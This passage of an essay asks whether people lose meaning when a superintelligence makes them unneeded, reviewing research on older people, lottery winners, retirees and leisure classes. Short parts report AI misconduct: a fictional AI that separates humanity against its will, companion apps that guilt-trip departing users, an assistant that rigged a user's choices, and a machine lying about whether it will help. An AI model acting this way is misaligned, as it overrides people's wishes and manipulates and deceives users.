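Suppose the pharmacist takes Amodei's advice and turns to her family. A benevolent superintelligence would also drive her father to his appointments, explain fractions to her son and listen to her sister at three in the morning, all better than she could. If life is meaningful partly because other people depend on us, she would lose that source of meaning even though the superintelligence had done nothing to her.

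She can't make other people need her again by refusing the machine's help herself, just as a button to send the humanoids away from Underhill's house would not have sent away his customers' humanoids. She would keep some agency and some stakes, because she could still mend her own roof and would get wet if it leaked. But her father would need a lift from her only if he refused the machine too.

The argument depends on the assumption that people do badly when nobody needs them. Banks made the same assumption when he gave the Culture its good works. Most of the evidence comes from old people, whose jobs have ended and whose children have grown up. One person interviewed for *Living Well with Dementia* loved knitting socks but had nobody to give them to. Another, who had been given easier work, probably out of kindness, said, "I used to trim trees and now they let me do the weeding".

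### A plant to water

In 1973, the administrator of a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut, held separate meetings for two floors with similar residents. The administrator told people on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves, and should decide how to arrange their rooms and tell the staff what they wanted changed. They could choose a plant to look after and pick one of two evenings to see a film. On the second floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents. They got plants too, but the nurses watered them, and the staff chose the film evening.

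The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin, who designed the experiment, suggested in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) that many old people in institutions are frail partly because they have almost nothing to decide. Three weeks after the meetings, nurses who did not know the study's purpose judged that 93% of the fourth-floor residents they rated had improved, compared with 21% on the second floor.

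The residents' own answers are less complete. The two groups had 91 members, but the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* gives a sample of 45 and a non-response rate of 51%. It also notes that the researchers randomly assigned the treatments to floors, not to individuals. If the fourth floor happened to have a kinder night nurse, the experiment could not distinguish her effect on its residents from that of the speech and the plants.

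Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 fourth-floor residents had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor (30%). Rodin and Langer reported in 1977 that chance was very unlikely to explain the difference, but they had miscalculated, and the journal published an erratum in 1978. On a standard test, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eleven, short of the usual threshold of one in twenty. Even this overstates the evidence, because the test treats residents who shared a floor as independent of one another. The result has nonetheless kept its reputation, and Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) told readers that the plants and choices had improved the residents' longevity.

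Even if the benefits were real, they might have had little to do with being needed. Residents on the fourth floor had a plant that needed watering, but they could also choose a film evening or move a chair, which gave them control without making them needed. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to compare a group with choices and no plant to a group with a plant to look after and no other choices.

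### When the visits ended

*Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged* (1976), by the psychologist Richard Schulz, comes closer to testing control by itself. Schulz randomly assigned 40 residents to four groups. Residents in one group decided when a student would visit and for how long. Students visited two other groups just as much, telling one group in advance when they would come and visiting the other unannounced. The last group had no visits.

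Residents who controlled the visits ended up in better health and spirits than those who got surprise visits or none. But they did no better than residents who only knew when to expect a visitor, so the benefit may have come from having something to look forward to.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the study ended, and published the results in 1978. The groups that had benefited from the visits had declined steeply, while the others had stayed about the same. Each group had started with only ten people, so a few illnesses could have made much of the difference. Still, Langer and Rodin's residents kept their plants and their sense of responsibility for themselves, whereas Schulz's residents lost the visits when the students left. Schulz's residents had enjoyed some control over the visits, but the students could stop coming, and nobody had depended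 on the residents for anything.

### Older volunteers in schools

The Baltimore Experience Corps Trial did give people someone to help. It placed volunteers aged 60 and over in primary schools to mentor children from kindergarten to third grade. Carlson and Rebok (2019) report in *The Impact of Meaningful Volunteer Engagement in Aging Adults* that volunteers worked 15 hours a week over two school years, helping with reading, maths, the library and behaviour. They describe the trial as the largest randomised trial of how volunteering affects thinking and memory in healthy older adults. It had 702 participants, 91% of them African American.

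The researchers randomly assigned participants to the programme or to a low-activity control group, according to *The Role of Education and Intellectual Activity on Cognition*. All the participants had wanted to volunteer and had passed tests of reading and general mental function, so the results may not apply to people who dislike children or can no longer follow a story.

The University of Queensland's *A Secret to Healthy Aging May Be What You Do for Others* reports that the programme increased volunteers' feelings of generativity, psychologists' word for wanting to contribute to younger generations and feeling that one does. *Study protocol of the ‘HEAL-HOA’ dual randomized controlled trial*, which describes a Hong Kong study of volunteering and loneliness, lists better mood, memory and walking speed among the benefits of the Baltimore trial and another Experience Corps trial.

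Random assignment makes it reasonable to say that the programme caused these improvements, but it is harder to say which part did. Volunteers walked to school several days a week, learned new tasks and met other volunteers and teachers. The organisers planned for the chance to help children to attract older people, who would then also get exercise, company and mental work, according to their description, which *What is the effect of intergenerational activities* reproduces. A fairer test of whether being needed helps would give the control group the same exercise, company and mental work but no children to help.

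Two further results seem to suggest that being needed matters, but neither is strong. Carlson and Rebok say that the benefits rose with the amount of volunteering, but volunteers' hours were not randomly assigned, and healthier people may have missed fewer days. *Social Volunteering in Aging Adults Increases Regions of the Amygdala* (Carlson, 2020) reports on brain scans of 112 participants. Parts of the left amygdala, a region involved in emotion and memory, changed in the volunteers compared with the control group. These changes correlated with increases in generativity, but the correlation narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

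### Feeling useful and living longer

Other researchers have asked older people how useful they feel and then tracked deaths among them. Gruenewald, Karlamangla and colleagues (2007), in *Feelings of Usefulness to Others, Disability, and Mortality in Older Adults*, followed Americans in their seventies for seven years. Of the 1,030 people they analysed, 621 frequently felt useful to friends and family, 349 sometimes did, and only 60 rarely or never did.

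People in the smallest group had about three times the odds of dying as those who frequently felt useful, though the range of uncertainty is wide, from 1.4 to 6.8 times. The researchers had allowed for age, education, exercise, smoking, depressed mood and several other differences. Almost a quarter of the sample died, and when deaths are that common, tripling the odds doesn't triple the risk. If 30 people in 100 die, the odds are 30 to 70. Tripling them gives 90 to 70, or about 56 deaths in 100, which is a little less than double.

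After the same adjustments, people who sometimes felt useful were no more likely to die than those who frequently felt useful. If feeling useful protects people, feeling it sometimes may be enough. Or perhaps those who never feel useful are an unusual group who were already unwell. A third of them had two or more chronic illnesses, against 22% of the people who frequently felt useful. Gruenewald and colleagues left chronic illness out of their final analysis because the difference was not statistically significant, but a real difference could easily fail that test in a group of 60.

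They did reduce the problem by choosing only people who could wash, dress and walk without help at the start. In a later analysis of the same cohort, people whose sense of usefulness stayed low or became low over three years died at 1.75 times the rate of others over the next nine years, after adjusting for age and similar factors. *Changes in perceived uselessness and risks for mortality* found a comparable pattern in China, which more than two dozen other factors explained only in part. However, old people who sense that their health is failing may feel useless before any questionnaire detects the illness that will kill them.

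In *Providing social support may be more beneficial than receiving it*, Brown and colleagues (2003) measured behaviour rather than feelings. Over five years, older married people who gave practical help to friends, relatives and neighbours, or emotional support to their spouses, were less likely to die. Receiving support made no difference to the risk of death once the researchers accounted for giving it. According to the University of Michigan's *People who give, live longer*, about three quarters of the participants had helped someone outside the household in the previous year, and those who helped nobody were more than twice as likely to die as those who gave some help.

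If giving help lengthens life and receiving it does not, a machine that did all the giving would take away the part that lengthens life. But healthier people are more able to help, for example by carrying a neighbour's shopping, and statistical adjustments for health are never perfect. Research on volunteering has the same problem. *Study protocol of a multi-center RCT testing a social-cognitive intervention* points out that most studies of volunteering lack random assignment, and that older people who are better off may be more likely to volunteer. Some long-term surveys have found no effect of volunteering on well-being.

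The experiments show that some programmes help older people, but they don't show that being needed is the reason. The cohort studies measure usefulness more directly but cannot establish cause. Together they make it plausible that people suffer when nobody needs them, though the size of the harm is unknown. A machine that kept old people healthy could prevent any extra deaths this causes, so only the evidence about how people feel would still apply.

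### How psychologists measure mattering

The sociologists Morris Rosenberg and Claire McCullough introduced mattering as a subject of research in *Mattering: Inferred Significance and Mental Health Among Adolescents* (1981). They described it as a feeling people get when others notice them, care what happens to them, or depend on them. In surveys, adolescents who felt that they mattered to their parents had higher self-esteem and were less depressed.

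Later researchers turned the idea into questionnaires. The General Mattering Scale has five questions about how important you are to others, how much attention they pay you, how much they would miss you, how interested they are in what you say and how much they depend on you. Each answer scores from 1 to 4. If people stopped depending on a retired nurse who had scored the maximum of 20, and her other answers stayed the same, her score would fall only to 17. Researchers using the scale could therefore find that people still felt they mattered after a machine had made them all unnecessary. The longer Mattering Index, which Gregory Elliott and colleagues published in 2004, would show this loss more clearly because it has a separate set of questions on reliance.

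A low score on a mattering scale might also miss the feeling of being invisible or insignificant to others. Gordon Flett and colleagues thought this was worse than merely lacking the feeling that one matters, so they developed an Anti-Mattering Scale (2022).

All these scales measure feelings, so a needless job like the shipyard supervisor's could bring the nurse's score back up to 20, as long as she believed the job was needed. *Self-worth systems in aging societies* (2026) connects older people's self-worth with what they give as well as what they receive. It also warns against concluding that old people have to be productive to be valuable, and counts storytelling, mentoring and grandparenting as ways of being useful. Storytelling would survive a superintelligence better than mentoring, because a machine could be a better mentor than any grandmother, but only she can say from experience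 how she felt on the day she left home.

### Partners made to order

In his January 2009 short story *Failed Utopia #4-2*, Yudkowsky imagined how people might lose their need for one another's love. A programmer builds an AI to make people happy, gives it 107 precautions, and makes it unwilling to lie or tamper with anyone's mind. The AI concludes that men and women cannot make each other as happy as possible without changes to their minds. So it moves all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere else far away, makes their bodies young, and creates partners best suited to each sex.

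Stephen Grass wakes up beside a woman who is five minutes old and more beautiful than anyone he has ever met. He learns that he will not see his wife Helen or his daughter for decades. The AI predicts his objection, but that objection isn't on its list of reasons to stop. One of the precautions shuts the AI down once 90% of people want it dead, which happens almost immediately, but its changes to the world remain.

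Some readers thought this didn't sound so bad. One said the struggle to reunite the two halves of the species would give people a noble purpose. Another complained that Stephen never thinks of a colleague or someone he plays board games with, as if men had no use for women except as lovers. That criticism seems fair, though it also makes the AI's mistake look worse, because the separation would break up friendships as well as marriages.

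The story is less clearly about being needed than it first appears. The new woman is conscious, frightened and knows nobody else, so she may need Stephen more than Helen ever did. But he has lost Helen and his daughter, and no improvement in his new companion could make up for that. The AI has already given him someone better suited to him, and he still wants his wife.

In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, an essay from the same month, Yudkowsky considered artificial lovers with no inner life. He argued that romance is among the most complicated things people do, because it combines sympathy, negotiation and outwitting one another. He thought people would lose much of this complexity if they turned to such lovers, and he imagined men retreating to one side of the galaxy and women to the other.

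One reader replied that a designer could make an artificial lover as challenging as a good chess program. Yudkowsky answered that a person would then either care about feelings that didn't exist or have stopped caring whether his partner had any. Another reader asked whether an artificial lover would be worse than involuntary celibacy. This case is harder for Yudkowsky, because nobody loses a partner when a man nobody wanted chooses a machine. He suggested that slight changes to the behaviour or desires of both sexes might remove 90% of the needless frustration, which is hard to reconcile with his warnings elsewhere about tampering with minds. He admitted that he couldn't argue that his wish for humanity to stay together should bind people who didn't share it.

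### Talking to a machine that needs nobody

Millions of people already talk to chatbots for company. De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect. In Rosenberg and McCullough's terms, users received attention from the chatbot, but no one came to depend on them.

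Over longer periods, the results are less encouraging. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot in Reducing Loneliness Over Time?* (Li et al., 2026), about 300 first-year university students texted a stranger from their year, messaged a supportive chatbot or kept a short journal for two weeks. The students who texted a stranger became less lonely, while the chatbot did not clearly help more than the journal. A stranger can also be lonely and glad of a reply, though the experiment doesn't show that this is why texting one helped.

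*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), the largest of these trials, assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and the products have changed a good deal since then.

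Some AI companions act as if they need their users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the companion used tactics such as making the user feel guilty or suggesting that it existed only for them. A user who stays to comfort the companion feels needed, but it would have been no worse off if the user had left.

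These studies provide little evidence about people who refuse to use the machines. If a man takes his worries to a chatbot instead of his brother, the brother may be the one who feels less needed, and none of the trials collected data from people in his position.

### Being wanted

The best reply to the whole worry extends Bostrom's point about visits and promises to love and friendship, which depend on being wanted as a particular person rather than on providing the best service. Nozick wrote in 1989 that someone in love does not look to trade up to a partner with more of the same good qualities. A 35-year-old engineer no longer needs his mother to cook or to help with fractions, but he rings her every Sunday because he wants to talk to her. Most parents would call that a success. He would also be worse off without those calls, and no machine could take her place in them, so he still needs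 her in a way that a better provider of services wouldn't change.

This covers much of what people care about most, but it does less for those who help strangers. A seven-year-old who can't read may become fond of the retired bus driver who teaches her, but her school took him on because she needed to learn. If a machine taught her better, he might never meet her. Many friendships begin because somebody needed a ladder, a lift or someone to watch the baby. The reply gives a reason why a better provider would not replace the friends people already have, but it doesn't show how they would make new ones.

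Old friends also have limited time. The AI in Yudkowsky's story tells Stephen that Helen will not stay faithful for the decades it will take him to reach her. In a more ordinary case, a woman might want her friend's company in particular but still spend most evenings with an artificial companion that is never tired or busy.

People with large families would probably notice these losses least. A widower whose only regular visitor is a volunteer who brings his lunch could lose more. She comes because he needs the food, and stays to talk. If a machine delivers a better lunch, she no longer needs to come, and he has nobody to talk to unless she has grown fond enough of him to visit anyway.

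## Lottery winners, retirees and leisure classes: lives without necessity

A superintelligence that provided for everyone would free people from having to earn a living. Most adults spend much of the week on things they have to do, but a few groups have already lived without that necessity. Lottery winners and heirs can sometimes stop working and still live comfortably, and pensioners usually have stopped. Some aristocracies lived for centuries on other people's labour.

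People in these groups have less at stake in what they do, because they will be fairly comfortable even if they do nothing. Most have gained agency, since money and free time let them do more of what they choose. These groups can therefore help show whether people need necessity as well as control over their lives. The best evidence comes from cases where luck or a change in the law freed some people from work and not others.

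### Lottery winners

The popular belief that winning the lottery makes nobody happier owes much to a 1978 study by the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, 29 people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group of 22 people who had not won. The winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 out of 5 and the comparison group at 3.8, a difference that chance could easily explain. Winners also reported less pleasure from ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking to a friend. The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* relies on this "classic study" to conclude that a lottery cannot buy happiness.

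The sample is too small to support that answer, because even a substantial benefit could have gone undetected. With 22 people in each group, the gap would have been statistically significant only if winners were happier by about 0.6 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) had much better data for *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*. They surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw, with an invitation that did not mention lotteries. Some had won a scratch-card prize that took them to a television studio, where they drew another ticket that determined their winnings. Two people who reached the studio in the same year could win very different sums by luck alone. Others played a subscription lottery, and the researchers compared each big winner with players of the same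 age and sex who held the same number of tickets but hadn't won.

Winners' life satisfaction was 0.037 standard deviations higher for every $100,000 they had won. A $500,000 prize would be worth a little over a third of a point on the survey's scale from 0 to 10, and there was no sign that the benefit had faded. If satisfaction kept rising at the same rate with larger prizes, a winner would need about $1.6 million to gain the 0.6 standard deviations that Brickman's study could have detected. Most of the improvement seemed to come from winners' greater satisfaction with their finances. They may also have been more satisfied with their spare time, but that result could be chance.

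The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The mental health result is more relevant here because the questionnaire covered feelings of being important, according to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's summary of the study, *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. At the pessimistic end of the uncertainty range, winners' scores fell by only about 0.02 standard deviations per $100,000. Winners evidently didn't become miserable, though their other answers could hide a small drop in how important they felt.

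Most lottery winners kept working, so they had little reason to feel less important at work. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used official records to follow about 200,000 Swedish lottery players of working age. Most of the prizes were small, but almost 1,500 were worth at least a million kronor (about $140,000), nearly six times what a typical Swede had to live on in 2000. People who won that much worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, earned 5.5% less, and were two percentage points less likely to have a job. The drop in earnings appeared almost immediately and lasted more than ten years.

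Lottery winners were no more likely than other players to change their employer, occupation or industry, though the money might have let them look for work they liked better. Their income from self-employment fell.

A million kronor is too little to free many people from work, so winners who keep their jobs may still want that freedom. Spread over 30 years, it comes to about 33,000 kronor a year, roughly a fifth of a typical income. A nurse with a fifth more to live on might sensibly drop an occasional shift and keep her job. Cesarini and colleagues found little sign that the response changed as prizes got larger, but few of the prizes would have supported a young person for life.

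### Heirs

Some heirs do stop working. *The Carnegie Conjecture* (Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen, 1993) used tax records to test the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie's claim that large inheritances put people off work. A single person who inherited about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as someone who inherited less than $25,000. Even so, most people with large inheritances may have kept working. If 1 in 20 people with small inheritances stopped, for example, 1 in 5 of those with large ones would have stopped.

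Inheritances provide less clear evidence than lottery wins. Someone who inherits $150,000 has probably lost a parent, while someone who inherits $10,000 may have lost an aunt, so grief could explain part of the gap between them. Many heirs also know that money is coming and plan for it. Holtz-Eakin and colleagues quote a newspaper's description of Warren Kendall, heir to an insurance fortune, who had taken about 250 cruises and spent at least half of each year at sea. Kendall had never held a job or wanted one, so a count of people who gave up their jobs would miss him.

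IZA World of Labor's research review *Inheritance, bequests, and labor supply* notes that an inheritance can help people start a business they could not otherwise have afforded, and that self-employed people tend to work longer hours. Heirs may therefore work either more or less than before. Data on their employment also don't show whether Kendall, on his 250th cruise, ever wished that someone on land needed him.

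### A thousand dollars a month

According to CBS News, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, announced in 2016 that he hoped to fund a study of what people would do if they were given money with no conditions. He asked whether they would sit around playing video games or create new things, and whether they would be happy and fulfilled. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reported the results of the trial that followed.

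Two non-profit organisations gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen people with low incomes in Illinois and Texas. A comparison group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they became eligible, and their households had been living on about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised a typical household's income by about 40%.

People who received it worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be employed. Their partners cut their hours by about as much.

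The researchers also asked participants to record, on a phone app, how they spent one weekday and one weekend day each month. Most of the freed time went to leisure, with smaller increases in activities such as driving and managing money. Recipients did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise, looking for work or improving themselves, and the data were precise enough to rule out even small increases. Differences in whom they spent time with were also small. The clearest was that they spent slightly less time with their boss, though this may have been chance.

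Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but not clearly more likely to start one. *Key Findings*, published by OpenResearch, which ran the trial, reports larger effects on education among younger adults, who may have worked less because they were studying. Single parents cut their work by 2.8 hours a week, more than other recipients did. Parents as a whole recorded no more childcare in their diaries than before.

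On Altman's question, people seem to have rested slightly more and created about as much as before. This may not be a fair test, because 12 minutes a day is too little time to create much.

They were not lastingly happier either. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but by the second it was no longer clearly higher than the comparison group's. The Swedish lottery winners stayed more satisfied for over a decade, but most of them still had some of their money years later. Recipients in the American trial saved almost nothing and knew the payments would end after three years. The money eased their need for income only for a while, and in the last year they did more to look for jobs.

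### Pensioners

Retirement frees far more time than a modest lottery win or a thousand dollars a month. Simply comparing pensioners with workers would be misleading, because many people retire because of poor health. Researchers therefore often use pension ages. If a country pays a pension from 65, many people stop work soon after turning 65, although their health is much the same as a few months earlier. A sudden change in well-being at that age is probably due to retirement.

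Studies that use this method still produce conflicting results. *Does Retirement Improve Health and Life Satisfaction?* (2018), by Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov, found that retirement made Americans more satisfied with their lives within four years, and healthier after that. Gabriel Heller-Sahlgren's *Retirement Blues* (2017), which covered ten European countries, found no short-term effect on mental health but considerable harm later. The studies cover different countries and use different measures, and a person can be satisfied with her life and still have symptoms of depression. We can't confidently predict which result a superintelligence would reproduce.

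Retirement affects people differently depending on whether they chose it. Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein found in 2012 that Germans who retired voluntarily were about as satisfied with life as before, because enjoying the free time offset their unhappiness at having less money. Those who were forced to retire became less satisfied. A superintelligence could replace the lost income, but if it did every job better than people could, almost nobody would have chosen to retire.

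Losing the mental exercise of work might also do harm. In *Mental Retirement* (2010), Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared people in their early sixties in the United States, England and eleven other European countries. Using differences between national pension rules, they estimated that retiring lowered scores by nearly five points on a word-recall test scored out of 20. Paul Bingley and Alessandro Martinello replied in 2013 that people in countries with earlier pensions had also spent less time at school, which exaggerated the effect.

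In a 2012 study, Norma Coe and colleagues looked at American men instead of comparing countries. The men's employers had offered them temporary incentives to retire early. Retirement made no clear difference to the thinking and memory of white-collar workers, and may even have improved those of blue-collar workers. Retirement might well be more stimulating than a repetitive job such as watching a conveyor belt.

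The evidence on deaths is equally mixed. In Austria, a change in unemployment insurance let workers in some regions leave their jobs up to three and a half years earlier than workers elsewhere. Andreas Kuhn, Jean-Philippe Wuellrich and Josef Zweimüller reported in 2010 that early retirement raised blue-collar men's chance of dying before 67 by 2.4 percentage points, or about 13%. They suspected that the men had taken up unhealthy habits. They found no such effect on women. In the Netherlands, Hans Bloemen, Stefan Hochguertel and Jochem Zweerink found in 2017 that male civil servants who accepted an unexpected chance to retire early were 2.6 percentage points less likely to die within five years.

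These men all count as early retirees, but the Dutch civil servants were accepting an attractive offer, while an Austrian who left a struggling factory through unemployment benefit may have felt he had little choice. The type of job probably matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation, since early retirement did not seem to harm the blue-collar men in Coe's study. Even if a superintelligence kept the Austrian healthy, he might still have hours each day with nothing to do.

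### Retiring from unemployment

Unemployed people have as much free time as pensioners but are usually much less happy. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed unemployed Germans who reached retirement age. Retiring changed their daily lives very little, since they had no job to leave, but they became substantially more satisfied. The researchers' explanation is that society expects people of working age to have a job but doesn't expect this of pensioners, so unemployed people stop falling short of that expectation when they retire.

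If they are right, part of the misery of unemployment comes from living in a society where other people work. That part might disappear if nobody were expected to work. This is one of the more encouraging findings for anyone who fears a life without necessity. However, people who had been unemployed for years may also have been glad to stop dealing with the job centre.

The classic study of unemployment, *Marienthal* (1933) by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, is less encouraging. It describes a village near Vienna that depended on a textile factory, which closed after the economic slump of 1929. Most of the village's 478 families had nobody in regular work. The villagers had plenty of time to read, but they borrowed about half as many books from the workers' library in 1931 as in 1929, even though the library had stopped charging for loans.

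The researchers also watched people walking down the main street. Many of the men stopped repeatedly, while most of the women kept going. The researchers asked men to write down how they had spent the day, but the men could remember very little. For part of his morning, one wrote that it had meanwhile become midday.

Many of the women had worked at the factory too, and some missed it, but they still had to cook, mend clothes and look after children with hardly any money. Jahoda and her colleagues described them as unpaid rather than unemployed. A husband and wife had lost the same employer and lived on the same income, but she had people depending on her all day and he had much less to do. Like some of the research on older people, this supports the idea that people need to be needed. It is far from proof, because an Austrian man in 1931 had also lost his standing as the family's breadwinner,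 and his wife had not.

Marienthal is also a bad model of plenty. Families lived on small relief payments that eventually ran out, and some were hungry. People worried about feeding their children have good reason not to read novels, even when they have the time.

### What work supplies besides pay

In *Employment and Unemployment* (1982), Jahoda argued that a job gives people several things besides the wages they take it for. It structures their day, brings them into contact with people outside the family, involves them in purposes larger than their own, gives them a position in society, and makes them do something regularly. She thought that people need these things, and that the unemployed suffer from losing them as well as their wages.

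A job is not the only way to get these five things. A retired magistrate who sings in a choir and chairs a housing association has all five without earning anything. But she has to arrange for herself what an employee gets by turning up to work, and people who are already demoralised may find that hard. A kind superintelligence could help with most of this by drawing up timetables and introducing people to one another. It would have more trouble giving people a shared purpose if it could achieve that purpose better without them.

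Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues tested whether work matters apart from money in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). They randomly assigned 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh to three groups. One group got paid work, another got the same amount of money without working, and the third got neither. Those who worked had much better psychological well-being than those who only got the money. When the researchers offered to let them continue for a while without pay, 66% of the workers were willing.

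The experiment supports Jahoda's theory better than the Marienthal study does, because both groups got the same money. It also suggests that a job can do people good even if somebody created it for their benefit, as the researchers did here. But refugees with almost nothing to do are in an unusual position, and they may have believed their work was useful to someone.

People may need only a little paid work to get its mental health benefits. In *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (2019), Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues used surveys that followed 71,113 British people of working age between 2009 and 2018. When people who had been unemployed or out of the labour force took paid work of up to eight hours a week, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% on average. Working longer hours brought no clear further benefit. Recovery may explain part of the 30% drop, because people who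 are already recovering from depression are more likely to take a small job.

If eight hours a week is enough, a society with very little work left could give each person one day of it a week. This would help while machines still left people something to do. But the people in Kamerāde's data worked for employers who wanted the job done. A superintelligence that could do everything would have to invent work to fill the eight hours, which would make the job an artificial purpose.

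### Leisure classes

The usual starting point for studying a whole class of people who live without necessity is *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) by the American economist Thorstein Veblen. He argued that the rich have to prove they can afford not to do anything useful, and that this can be hard work. They learn dead languages, practise elaborate manners and keep expensive animals that have no practical use. Veblen repeats a story about a king of France who let himself be roasted in front of a fire because the official whose job was to move his chair was away.

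Veblen also thought that people deeply dislike futility, even when their status depends on being useless. Rich people therefore took on many social duties and founded societies with worthy names to feel they had a purpose. Veblen was as much a satirist as a social scientist and gives few figures, but the French court offers some support for his account.

At Versailles, nobles competed for the right to hand the monarch a garment or hold a candle at bedtime. Madame Campan, who served Marie Antoinette, described in her memoirs how the queen stood undressed one winter's day, waiting for her chemise. A lady-in-waiting was about to hand it to her when a duchess of higher rank arrived and had to take over. Then the queen's sister-in-law, who outranked the duchess, came in. The queen waited with her arms folded, shivering, while the chemise passed from one woman to the next.

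In *The Court Society* (1969), the sociologist Norbert Elias explained why nobody put a stop to this. Each duty marked somebody's rank, so anyone who gave one up would fall behind a rival. Even a queen who hated the ceremony could not drop it without insulting the people whose privilege it was. These invented duties had real stakes, because a noble who lost the king's favour could also lose offices and income. So the courtiers flattered him, much as Sparrow expects people to pander to a superintelligence.

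A superintelligence could not give everyone high rank. At Versailles a duchess could sit on a stool in the queen's presence while most other women had to stand, and the stool would have conferred no status if everyone had been given one. Competing for rank would therefore still give people some purpose in a solved world. But they would be striving for something that one person can gain only if another loses it, which seems a poor use of unlimited wealth. Football leagues are also zero-sum, but losing a match does not usually threaten anyone's livelihood.

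In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people in advanced countries would be four to eight times as rich and would no longer have to struggle for a living. He worried about how they would use their freedom. The rich of his own day already had that freedom, and he thought the outlook was "very depressing" to judge by their behaviour. He mentioned the nervous breakdowns of well-off wives who no longer had to cook or clean and had found nothing more amusing to do.

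Keynes suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts, or a fifteen-hour week, to satisfy people's need to do something. Kamerāde's results imply that people may need even less work than that. But Keynes expected this change by 2030, and with four years left, most full-time workers in rich countries still work more than twice those hours. His own essay may partly explain why. He thought wealth could satisfy the needs people have regardless of what their neighbours own, but perhaps not the desire to feel superior to them.

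He may have been too gloomy about the rich. Charles Darwin lived on family money and investments and spent eight years studying barnacles because he wanted to understand them. Veblen's aristocrats avoided useful activity to set themselves apart from people who had to work. If nobody had to work, idleness would no longer impress anyone, so they would have one less reason to waste time.

### How far the comparison goes

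Nearly all of these people could still be useful. A Swedish lottery winner who gave up her job could help other people by looking after her grandson or working at a food bank, much as older volunteers helped in Baltimore's schools. French nobles commanded regiments. Even Kendall could have left his cruise ship and trained as a paramedic. They didn't have to work, but there was still useful work to do, and anyone who felt empty could take it up. Darwin still had discoveries to make about barnacles, and he would have valued his freedom less if a machine had already published them all. In Bostrom's terms, most of these people had not reached even shallow redundancy, and none had reached deep redundancy.

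They also lived among people who worked, and a superintelligence would remove some of the drawbacks of that. A man who retires at 50 may find that his friends are busy until Friday evening. In *Time as a Network Good* (2014), Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim examined surveys of about half a million Americans and found that unemployed people, like workers, felt better at weekends, even though they had no job to get away from. Much of the improvement came from having other people to spend time with. If everyone were free all week, weekdays might be more like weekends, so lottery winners and pensioners may make universal leisure look lonelier than it would be.

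But living among workers also had advantages for the idle. Workers drove the pensioners' buses and made the courtiers' shoes, and the idle could admire, employ or marry people whose work was needed. An heir with no ambitions could be proud that his sister was a surgeon. If a machine did her job too, he would need another reason to be proud of her.

The biggest difference from life with a superintelligence is that none of these people knew a machine that could do everything better. The factory in Marienthal closed because it could not sell its cloth profitably, and its workers could hope that another would open. A pensioner who mends her neighbour's gate knows that it would otherwise stay broken. Most Swedish lottery winners kept their jobs when they could have worked much less, which is some evidence that people will keep working when they don't strictly have to. We have no idea how many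 would have done so if a machine had already finished their work.

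## Yudkowsky's proposal: improve the rules of the world, then stop helping

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky suggests that a machine that could do everyone's work should instead improve the rules of the world, keep them simple enough to understand, and then answer nobody's requests. One new rule might be that people no longer age. *31 Laws of Fun* suggests another, that the penalties for mistakes be proportionate. You could still blister your hand on a hot stove, but glancing away for two seconds would not put you in a wheelchair for life.

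### Two ways to help too much

Yudkowsky thinks of helping someone as pushing her future in roughly the direction she is already pushing it. He sees two dangers. Help can be so strong that her choices no longer affect what happens to her, or she can trust it so much that she stops trying.

A person can have either problem without the other. The man whose AI assistant rigged his list of flats compared the flats as carefully as ever, but his choice made no difference. Warren Kendall, on his 250th cruise, could have changed a great deal himself, but he had little reason to try.

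Since the second danger depends on what people believe, a machine might try to avoid it by falsely telling people that they were on their own, then rescuing them if things went badly. Yudkowsky remarks that this did not work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the American central bank before and during the financial crisis of 2008. He presumably means that banks took risks because they expected a rescue whatever officials told them.

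A superintelligence might lie more convincingly, but Yudkowsky still rejects lying because people would then only believe they were steering their own lives. He also considers altering people so that they keep trying even when sure of help, but he is as wary of this as of other changes to people's minds.

### The $250 gift

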